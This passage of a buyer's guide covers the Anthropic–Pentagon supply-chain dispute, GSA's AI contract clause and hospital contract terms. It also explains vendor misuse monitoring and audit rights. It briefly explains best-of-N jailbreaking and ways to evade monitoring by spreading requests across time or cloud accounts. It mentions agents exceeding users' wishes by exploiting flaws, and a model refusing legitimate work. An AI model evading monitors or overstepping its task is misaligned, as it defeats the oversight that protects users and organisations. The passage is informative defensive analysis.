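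The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

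An actual operation also added to the mistrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence software company Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

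Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

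Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He made the formal supply chain determination on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

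### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that each has its own route to court. Anthropic therefore sued twice on 9 March, challenging one designation before Judge Rita Lin in the federal district court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
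|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: court blocked it | 8 April: court left it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: court set it aside | 25 September: court upheld it, 2–1 |

Judge Lin's March order also halted Trump's ban across the federal government. In April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the risk of a court managing military purchases during an active conflict.

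In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which came after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it, and was still discussing using Mythos in sensitive work. She thought this made little sense if officials really feared sabotage.

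The D.C. Circuit's majority reached the opposite conclusion under the 2018 law, which defines supply chain risk more broadly. The judges read that definition to cover the risk that anyone may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. They wrote that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower definition in the other law.

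The two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing to accept a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Lin's finding is somewhat more persuasive for the government's broadest measures, because a disagreement about military uses does not explain a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

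Both courts also considered whether Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into models that the department was already running. The D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Both points can be true, because a customer that controls its own copy is safe from sudden changes to that copy but depends on the vendor again when it wants a better model.

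Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law's references to sabotage and malicious functions show that Congress meant deceptive acts, and that a supplier openly enforcing its contract does not commit one. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### The position in late 2026

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so Claude is still excluded from the department's supply chain. Lin's ruling against the other designation also stands, as do her orders against the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal.

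On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split panel and the conflict over motive also make a rehearing plausible.

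Anthropic estimates that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Other companies' customers can also be affected. A software firm that sells the same Claude-based records system to military and civilian hospitals would have to remove Claude from the military version, and might remove it from the civilian version too if maintaining a single version is cheaper. A civilian hospital should ask its software supplier whether it does defence work and, if so, which model it would use instead. Mayer Brown advises contractors to check their existing contracts for supply chain risk clauses.

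### Should a supplier limit lawful government use?

The government's best argument concerns accountability for military decisions. Legislators and courts set the limits on what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. If each supplier adds its own limits, a commander has to know how a company's executives would interpret "mass surveillance" before relying on its product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty. The D.C. Circuit's majority also worried that an overly constrained model might stop unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

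Anthropic's best argument is that it knows what its model can't do. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for AI. A use can be lawful simply because legislators never imagined it. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain location records, social media posts and purchase histories for millions of people, but until recently it had no practical way to read them all.

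The argument about reliability is weaker than it looks, because the department can test a model too and knows far more about weapons. It might reasonably decide that Claude is good enough for some narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles. The argument about surveillance is stronger, because testing can't show whether a democracy ought to allow something, and the agency that wants the new power is a poor judge of whether the law has kept up.

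In public, the Pentagon and Anthropic were not far apart. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The department thought Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered those uses. If that was right, neither side would have lost much by conceding, so the dispute was over borderline cases and who would decide them.

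The department's argument is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier for its terms. Lin accepted that the department could choose any vendor it liked, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that cancelling one contract would not remove Claude, because contractors' systems feed into the department's, and that examining every contractor's use of it would be slow and uncertain. That reasoning supports an exclusion from defence work, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude for anything else.

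### The government's own AI clause

During the department's contract dispute with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) was writing a standard term for use in many contracts. It published the draft, clause GSAR 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the two events. GSA had already removed Anthropic from its contract programmes, and its draft required AI providers to accept any "lawful Government purpose", much like the term Anthropic had refused.

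According to the law firm Jenner & Block, industry objected to the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign components, its unlimited licence and the informal way GSA was making the rule. On 17 June GSA published a revised draft for formal comment. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out the main changes.

| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
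| Scope | AI that a contractor supplies or uses in performing a GSA contract | Large language models that process government data |
| Licence | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose, for the length of the contract | GSA dropped the sweeping licence |
| Foreign AI | Ban on components that non-US entities make, develop or control | Preference for models that US-incorporated entities develop, manage and operate |
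| Termination for cause | No notice-and-cure protection | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem first |

The licence was the most important change for usage restrictions. Under the March draft, a vendor selling to an agency would have given up the right to forbid any lawful use, including uses nobody had foreseen at signing. The June draft left more room for the vendor's usage policy.

The change on foreign AI mattered to contractors that build on open models. Their products might contain a Chinese open-weight model or a small software library maintained by a developer in Germany. The March draft could have excluded both, while the June draft made American origin a preference.

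The notice-and-cure term gave contractors a chance to respond before losing the business, which Anthropic never got from the Defense Department. The term protects a contractor less if the agency can suspend the model in the meantime, and GSA has strengthened that power since June.

GSA has now issued the final clause as a "class deviation", an exception to its normal purchasing rules that contracting officers can apply immediately, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October, and officers may add it to existing contracts. It still has to go through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, so the wording could change again.

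The June draft let an agency suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while the final text lets it do so at any time. Will does not list a return of the lawful-purpose licence among the changes since June. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25 per cent of the affected order.

The final clause exempts contractors from passing its foreign-control requirements on to suppliers of models whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public. The exemption doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights, which include many of the strongest open-weight models.

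The final clause also takes precedence over any conflicting terms of service or click-through agreement, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), so an agency employee can't accidentally give away the government's rights by clicking "I accept". The clause overrides a restriction in a usage policy only if the two conflict. Without a licence for every lawful purpose, fewer restrictions are likely to conflict with the clause.

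### What a private buyer can negotiate

A hospital usually needs to know for certain whether perhaps a dozen specific uses are allowed, and a vendor can settle that without abandoning its usage policy. The hospital is unlikely to win the right to every lawful use, and it rarely needs that right.

The most useful request is for written confirmation that the vendor permits the uses on the hospital's list. For discharge letters, the entry might read: "Clinical staff use the model to draft discharge letters from patient records; a doctor reviews and signs each letter before release." This states both the purpose and the condition, so both sides know what the hospital has to do. The confirmation should go into the signed order form. An email from a salesperson is better than nothing, but the vendor may later argue that it never became part of the contract.

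The Defense Department's tailored policy shows that Anthropic will write different rules for a customer it wants badly enough. A single hospital can't expect that. It has a better chance with a narrow request, such as permission to train its fallback model on letters that Claude drafted, because the vendor gives up almost nothing by agreeing. A group of hospitals that buys together could ask for more.

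The confirmation should also cover refusals. The CDC got help when Claude blocked its work, but a smaller customer might wait much longer. The hospital could ask the vendor to investigate within five working days if the model repeatedly refuses a confirmed use. It could also ask for the right to end the contract without penalty if the vendor can't fix the problem within a month. That right is a more realistic demand than a guarantee against refusals, because Anthropic and OpenAI won't promise that a model will answer every request.

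Usage policies can change during a contract. Under GSA's final clause, a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, makes its outputs significantly more biased or degrades its performance. A hospital should ask for 90 days' notice before a policy change takes effect, and for the old rules to apply to confirmed uses until the contract is renewed. The vendor will want exceptions for changes in the law and serious new risks, which is reasonable if it has to name the law or describe the risk.

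Changes in ownership need the same treatment. If a fund with Chinese owners buys a majority of the hospital group, Anthropic's ownership rule could end the group's access on the day of the sale. The group should ask how the vendor defines control and request a transition period of several months, as far as the law allows. It should also check its contracts with AI vendors before accepting an investor, since renegotiating afterwards will be much harder.

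Finally, the hospital needs a way to contest the vendor's reading of the policy before losing service. In Anthropic's case against the Defense Department, the department sent its supporting evidence on 19 March, after it had already excluded Anthropic, and rejected the company's response on 3 June. The D.C. Circuit then held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. A customer that can appeal only after a cutoff may spend eleven weeks without the service even if it wins.

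The hospital should therefore ask for more than written reasons and a quick appeal. It should also ask the vendor to hear its response before restricting a confirmed use, and to keep the service running until someone who didn't make the original decision has considered the appeal. The vendor will insist on acting at once in an emergency, such as when someone is using a doctor's stolen credentials to write malware, but a disagreement over whether a discharge letter counts as medical advice doesn't justify acting that quickly.

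## How vendors monitor their customers

A vendor can enforce its usage policy only if it can see what customers do. Anthropic and OpenAI both run filters that check each request as it arrives, and customers with sensitive data have often accepted those filters on condition that the vendor stored nothing. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped agreeing to that condition for its strongest models because some misuse shows up only when a system compares many requests. Its customers objected, and both vendors have since designed systems that store the history of requests where their employees can't see it.

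### Misuse spread over many requests

Suppose an office is planning a surprise party for Maria. On Monday a colleague asks her which cake she likes. On Wednesday another asks when she finishes work on Friday, and on Thursday someone else asks whether she is allergic to nuts. Each question is ordinary, but Maria may well guess what is going on, though only if she remembers the earlier ones.

A filter that checks one request and then discards it can't connect that request to others. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A hospital's security team might have good reasons to ask any one of these questions, but together they might point to a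 cyberattack.

Attackers can also use best-of-N jailbreaking, which means sending hundreds of slight variations of a blocked request in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops 99 per cent of such attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The many failures would reveal the attack, but only if the system kept a record of them.

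AI agents make it easier to divide the work of an attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Stored history can also miss some attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic says it needs to keep data for a meaningful period but has not explained why that should be 30 days. An attacker could outlast that period by spreading requests over several months, or could split them between an Amazon account and a Google account. Each cloud company keeps its own records of Claude traffic, so each would probably have a record of only half the pattern.

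### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Covered Models took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies on every platform. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, most customers had nothing to change because they had never had zero data retention (ZDR). Organisations with ZDR had to turn on storage before they could use the new models.

A direct customer could turn on storage for one workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep zero data retention (ZDR) in the others. On Microsoft's cloud, a customer needed a separate subscription to do this. On Amazon Bedrock, if a hospital has chosen ZDR and requests a model that requires storage, AWS blocks the request. But if the hospital has never chosen a setting for that region, AWS applies the model's default, so patient notes could be stored without anyone at the hospital having decided to store them.

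Some Amazon customers had turned on data sharing to get Fable before the US government's order removed it in June, and InfoQ (2026) advised them to restore zero retention themselves. A hospital that changes a privacy setting for one model should record the change so that staff can reverse it if the model is withdrawn.

By default, Anthropic's employees can't read stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It offers access logs and customer-managed encryption keys only to eligible organisations, so other customers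 have to trust Anthropic to check its own log.

### Customers who held back

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, but it names only one organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models. The foundation decided not to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic had promised not to use the retained data for training or anything else unrelated to safety. That promise may not have been enough for the foundation, because its tests lose their value if the questions leak.

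A regulated company, such as a bank, may have to notify its clients and rewrite its contracts with them if it lets another company store its data. Rules also restrict who may read some of its documents, and an Anthropic reviewer would not be allowed to.

In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could seriously harm its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. This is some evidence that Anthropic believed its own safety argument, since a company has little reason to risk losing sales over a rule it considers useless. But the argument shows only that someone has to keep the history, not that Anthropic has to hold it or that its employees have to be able to read it.

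### Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August, about a week after Anthropic's risk report, it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems would compare related requests, and OpenAI's employees would see neither the prompts nor the replies. OpenAI was already testing the system with early customers and said it would let the company continue to offer zero data retention.

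Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company developed EFS with more than 100 customers. Eight members of a risk group for large financial institutions helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person might look at the data. Help Net Security describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers, so a small hospital should check whether EFS suits an organisation without a security department like a bank's.

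Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR, so it did not have the stored history for them that it had called essential a few weeks earlier. The risk was probably smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic chose which organisations were eligible and its filters still checked every request. But someone using a bank employee's stolen credentials would also have benefited from the missing history.

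Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Eligible customers can use EFS if they buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, but it is not yet available on Microsoft's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, filling in the access request form does not guarantee access.

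OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. As of early December, it does not appear to have published the paper or announced a general rollout. OpenAI requires extra safety processing for ZDR customers who use GPT-6 Cyber, its restricted security model, and this may be the same system under another name. A hospital that wants Private Safety Processing should ask OpenAI for the white paper and a start date before including it in a plan.

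Hospitals with temporary ZDR on Amazon Bedrock will lose it on 31 December 2026, and AWS will then keep all their traffic to these models for up to 30 days. A hospital that wants the data in its own storage instead should set up EFS before that date and confirm with AWS that it is working.

### The two designs compared

The table compares EFS, as of its November beta, with Private Safety Processing, as OpenAI described it in August.

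| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | The customer's own account at Amazon or Google | The customer's own infrastructure, or encrypted storage at OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What software reads it | Automated monitoring run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on their own platforms | OpenAI's automated systems |
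| What signal comes out | A "Safety Case" for the customer, without prompts or replies | A full alert for the customer; only a category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides whether to act on the signal |
| Who can suspend the account | Anthropic, or the cloud company for its own service | OpenAI |
| What it costs | No fee from Anthropic; the customer pays for storage and data transfer | No price announced |

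Storage costs will rarely matter. A discharge letter with 3,000 tokens of notes and a 500-token reply comes to about 14 kilobytes of text. At 400 letters a day, that is about 170 megabytes a month. Programming agents produce far more text because they may send the same long files to the model repeatedly.

Anthropic listed customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options in September. A hospital should check that it has turned on all three, because using its own storage alone may not rule out human review.

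Customer-held keys may also protect less than the hospital expects, because monitoring software has to decrypt a conversation before scanning it, wherever the conversation is stored. Holding the keys lets the hospital record when the software uses them and withdraw permission. Withdrawing permission would stop the monitoring, but the vendor might then refuse to serve the hospital's requests. The hospital should ask what happens if it withdraws permission or if a key stops working by accident.

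### Deciding on a flag without reading the conversation

A hospital laboratory studying an outbreak of a dangerous infection might ask many questions about how the microbe spreads, and the monitoring might flag the pattern as possible weapons research. Under the 30-day rule, one of Anthropic's reviewers could open the conversation, see that it was ordinary laboratory work and close the case without involving the hospital.

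Under OpenAI's design, its employees would see only a category and a severity, perhaps "biology" and "high". They could suspend the account on that basis without being able to read what the laboratory had asked. To appeal, the hospital could share relevant information with OpenAI, but it might have to give up some of the privacy the system was supposed to protect. It would need someone who could quickly remove patients' names from the evidence.

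Anthropic says that EFS flags go directly to the customer and that its employees need not review anything, but it did not say in its September announcement whether it also receives a copy of the signal. Its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic from customers with temporary ZDR, and its commercial terms let it suspend those customers. A hospital should ask whether an EFS flag alone can lead to a suspension, and who would make that decision on Bedrock, where AWS runs the monitoring.

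Vendors can also respond in ways customers may not notice. According to Anthropic, if a classifier detects likely spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the prompt to steer Claude's answer. A hospital that gets strangely evasive replies should ask the vendor whether a safeguard is involved.

Human review by the vendor reduces customers' privacy, but it also helps the vendor avoid suspending innocent customers. Keeping reviewers away from patient records or legal advice is usually worth the extra work of appealing a mistaken suspension, though it may not be for a team that writes ordinary software.

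### How a vendor could prove that its staff see nothing

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their plans, neither explained how its software could read data that its employees could not, and neither had published an independent audit, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia thinks OpenAI's design is feasible because security teams have worked with similar signals for decades, but he expects it to be hard to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

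One technical safeguard is confidential computing, in which a processor runs the monitoring program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read. The processor then produces a signed statement identifying exactly which program is running, a step called remote attestation. The customer's key system checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the customer has approved that program. If a vendor employee swapped in a program that copied conversations to a file, the statement would no longer match the approved program and the data would stay encrypted.

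In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, proposes using these methods for safety checks. Tetali argues that they give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Updates are difficult because a vendor may want to change its monitoring program every time attackers find a new trick. A hospital can't examine every new version, so it would have to trust the vendor or an outside expert to approve them.

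OpenAI's August preview does not mention confidential computing or attestation. Unless a vendor shows such evidence, a buyer should treat "our employees cannot read your data" as a promise about a system setup that the vendor could change.

### What "zero" leaves out

Zero data retention (ZDR) has always had exceptions. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse material and reviews them manually, even for ZDR customers. A hospital that sends clinical photographs of children should ask how OpenAI handles mistaken flags.

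Some features can't work without storing data. Anthropic lists several that may override a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It also lists products that the agreement doesn't cover unless Anthropic agrees otherwise.

| What the customer uses | Effect on zero data retention |
|---|---|
| Files API, for uploading documents and reusing them | Anthropic keeps each file until the customer deletes it |
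| Structured outputs, for replies in a fixed format | Anthropic stores some cached data for up to 24 hours |
| Prompt caching and certain batch requests | May override the agreement |
| Beta products, Claude for Work, Claude Max | Not covered |

A programmer can easily create an exception without realising it. For example, if a hospital's records software uploads a scanned patient file once and refers to it in later requests, Anthropic keeps the scan until somebody deletes it. The hospital should decide which features its software may use and ask its supplier to confirm the list after each major update.

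Staff can also bypass the agreement by using personal accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR has never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans. If a doctor pastes notes into a personal account, the protection the hospital negotiated does not cover them.

When the customer stores the data under EFS, a newer system, the vendor keeps no copy after the transfer, but the customer still has a full record of prompts and replies. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says customers will probably have to keep that record for 30 days, as before. Help Net Security found no stated length for the monitoring window, so a hospital should get the figure in writing.

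Who holds the data matters most when a court orders its disclosure. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never held their data. A hospital that uses EFS holds the data itself, so a court could order the hospital to produce it in a dispute with a patient. Neither vendor has said whether someone suing the AI company could also obtain logs stored on a customer's servers.

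### Staffing the alert queue

Anthropic already advised API customers to set up their own human review of prompts that a model or filter marks as harmful. With EFS, that review becomes the main one, so a hospital that accepts the system takes on work that Anthropic's reviewers used to do.

A Safety Case arrives in the hospital's cloud storage or through an API, and the hospital can feed it into the software that collects its other security alerts. Because the case contains no prompts or replies, a reviewer has to find the conversation in the hospital's own records and work out who sent the requests. The reviewer then decides whether the requests were legitimate, and may have to disable a credential or stop an agent. Some cases will involve no bad intent, because EFS also looks for agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

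The work of reviewing flagged sessions depends mostly on the number of false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a hospital group has 50,000 AI sessions a month, one of which involves serious misuse. If the monitoring catches that session and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, reviewers get about 51 cases, only one of them real. At 45 minutes each, the cases take about 38 hours a month, or roughly a quarter of one person's job. After dozens of false alarms, that person may also read less carefully. The hospital group should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on traffic like its own, or measure it during a trial.

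A quarter-time post also doesn't cover nights and weekends. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time employees can cover, even before holidays and sickness. Most hospitals would do better to assign these cases to an existing on-call rota or security contractor. If the contractor's staff will read the conversations, the hospital has to check whether they are allowed to see patient data.

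The reviewers also need a deadline and the authority to disable a doctor's AI access at any hour without waiting for a committee. They should know how to restore access if the alarm was false. If the records expire after 30 days, someone has to copy the relevant ones before then. The hospital should tell its staff in advance that colleagues may read their prompts.

When the hospital holds the data itself, it also becomes responsible for a large, readable collection of patient notes. A badly configured storage account could expose more of them than a single intercepted request would. The hospital should give access only to the people who review cases, and delete the records as soon as the monitoring rules allow.

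These duties fall to someone else when a hospital gets AI inside another company's product. Anthropic is working to support such products under EFS, but the software firm may then hold the patient notes in its own cloud account, and its employees may review the flags. The hospital should ask the firm who those employees are and when they would tell the hospital about a flag, because a smaller company's reviewers may have taken the place of Anthropic's.

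### Terms to ask for

| Subject | What the hospital should ask for |
|---|---|
| Retention period | A maximum number of days for ordinary content and another for flagged content, with the same limits for the cloud company and the software supplier |
| Human access | No access by the vendor's staff without the hospital's consent or, failing that, only to flagged conversations and only by trained reviewers |
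| Permitted purposes | Safety monitoring and legal duties only, with no training of models or classifiers |
| Access logs | A record of each time a person opened the hospital's data, with the date, reason and extent |
| Notice of flags | The category, severity, time and account for every flag, and a statement of what the vendor itself received |
| Appeal | The right to answer a flag with redacted extracts, which the vendor deletes when the case closes |

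The limit on how long the vendor can keep flagged content is easy to miss. Without it, the vendor may keep even conversations flagged by mistake for far longer than 30 days. The hospital should ask the vendor to delete a conversation within a few days of clearing it.

A buyer should also settle where its data will be stored. If a hospital using Bedrock lets AWS spread its requests over several regions, AWS stores each retained request in the region that processed it. A European hospital may therefore need to limit this routing to European regions, even if its own account is in Frankfurt.

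Customers who qualify for EFS already get much of what this table lists. A hospital that doesn't qualify has less bargaining power, and should probably concentrate on asking for access logs and notice when its activity is flagged. The vendor can provide both easily without weakening its monitoring. The hospital will find it harder to rule out human access for the strongest models, so for its most sensitive work it can use an older Claude model, which the 30-day rule doesn't cover.

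The contract should set a deadline for the vendor to tell the hospital about flagged activity. If the vendor suspects a stolen credential, the hospital should ask for an alert within an hour, because any request made before then may come from the thief. If the activity might only be a laboratory studying an outbreak, notice within a day is soon enough, provided the vendor leaves the account running in the meantime.

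## Audit rights: what a customer can check

A vendor may promise to delete patient notes after 30 days or to keep serving the same model, but the customer can't see the vendor's machines to check. An audit right is a contractual right to inspect the other party's records, systems or controls, directly or through an independent auditor. Before asking for one, a hospital should decide which of four things it wants to check, because evidence about one is little help in checking the others.

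| What the hospital wants to check | Evidence | Who can see it | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Auditors' reports and certificates | Mostly customers who accept confidentiality terms | Anything outside the scope, or after the audit period |
| Handling of its data | Inspections, vendor policies, access logs | The customer, within limits, and regulators | Whether someone made a copy that no log recorded |
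| Identity and behaviour of the model | The customer's own tests | Anyone who can send requests | Why the behaviour changed |
| Safety commitments | Published frameworks and test results, outside evaluations | The public sees summaries; regulators and chosen evaluators see more | Whether the vendor left out unfavourable results |

### Reports and certificates

Most customers get an assurance report instead of inspecting the vendor themselves. The most common is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses a vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type I report, the auditor checks the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls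 worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

An auditor might pick 25 former employees of the vendor and check how quickly the vendor disabled their accounts. That is useful to a hospital, since a former employee with a working account might be able to read stored prompts. But the auditor doesn't ask the model medical questions, so the vendor could replace a good model with one that gets drug doses wrong and still pass the same tests.

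Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, are more relevant to safety. A certification body checks whether the company has an AI policy, names the people responsible, assesses risks and effects on people, and reviews its own work. But the certificate covers only the management process. The standard sets no maximum error rate for drug doses and no minimum share of harmful requests that a model must refuse. A company could therefore identify a serious risk, record its reasons for accepting it, release the model and keep its certificate.

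OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also treats security and safety separately. OpenAI describes its security programme as aligned with ISO 27001 and three related standards, and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. It says ISO 42001 informs its approach to safety risks, which it assesses with its own tests of each model. A company can align itself with a standard without holding a certificate, so the hospital should ask to see the certificate and check which products it covers.

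The SOC 2 report is confidential. On a Salesforce compliance site that carries OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report*, readers must confirm that they have authority to accept the confidentiality terms for their employer. A hospital's security analyst may need a manager to accept the terms first.

The auditor's opinion at the front of the report is the least informative part. Later sections list the tests that failed and the vendor's explanations. If the scope leaves out the cloud company that stores the data, the hospital needs that company's report as well. The report also lists controls that customers have to run themselves, such as removing former employees' access. The dates matter more for AI than for most software. A report whose period ended in September 2026 can't cover a system that the vendor launched in November.

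### Inspecting how a vendor handles data

OpenAI limits customers to one inspection a year, at their own expense. Its *Data Processing Addendum* also requires the inspection to be necessary to confirm that OpenAI is handling the customer's data as agreed. The customer must have a confidentiality agreement in place and disrupt OpenAI's business as little as possible. The *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum*, which covers another OpenAI product, allows an audit only if the customer has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. This condition is hard to meet because a customer may need an inspection to find such grounds.

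Both rights also depend on data protection law. European law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits, so a hospital in Spain has a firm basis for requesting one. US health-privacy rules require a supplier to open its records to the government, but they don't give the hospital the same right. An American hospital should therefore ask for an audit right in its contract.

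The hospital should also decide in advance how it would use the right. To test deletion, it could send ten requests about invented patients with unusual names and wait until the retention period has passed. The vendor would then search for those names in live storage, backups and flagged records while the hospital's auditor watches. This is a better test than asking to see the vendor's deletion policy, which proves very little. Finding a name would prove that deletion had failed. If the search found none, that would be good evidence about the systems searched, but there could still be a copy somewhere else. Logs of access by the vendor's staff have the same weakness.

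Some vendors will refuse to grant audit rights. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to ask for audit rights over security and data practices, but accepts that they can't inspect every part of an AI system. If a vendor can't explain how its system works, the article suggests asking for a higher liability cap or a broader promise to cover the customer's losses. The vendor would then carry more of the cost if something goes wrong, though the hospital would have no more information about the system.

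### How common audit terms are

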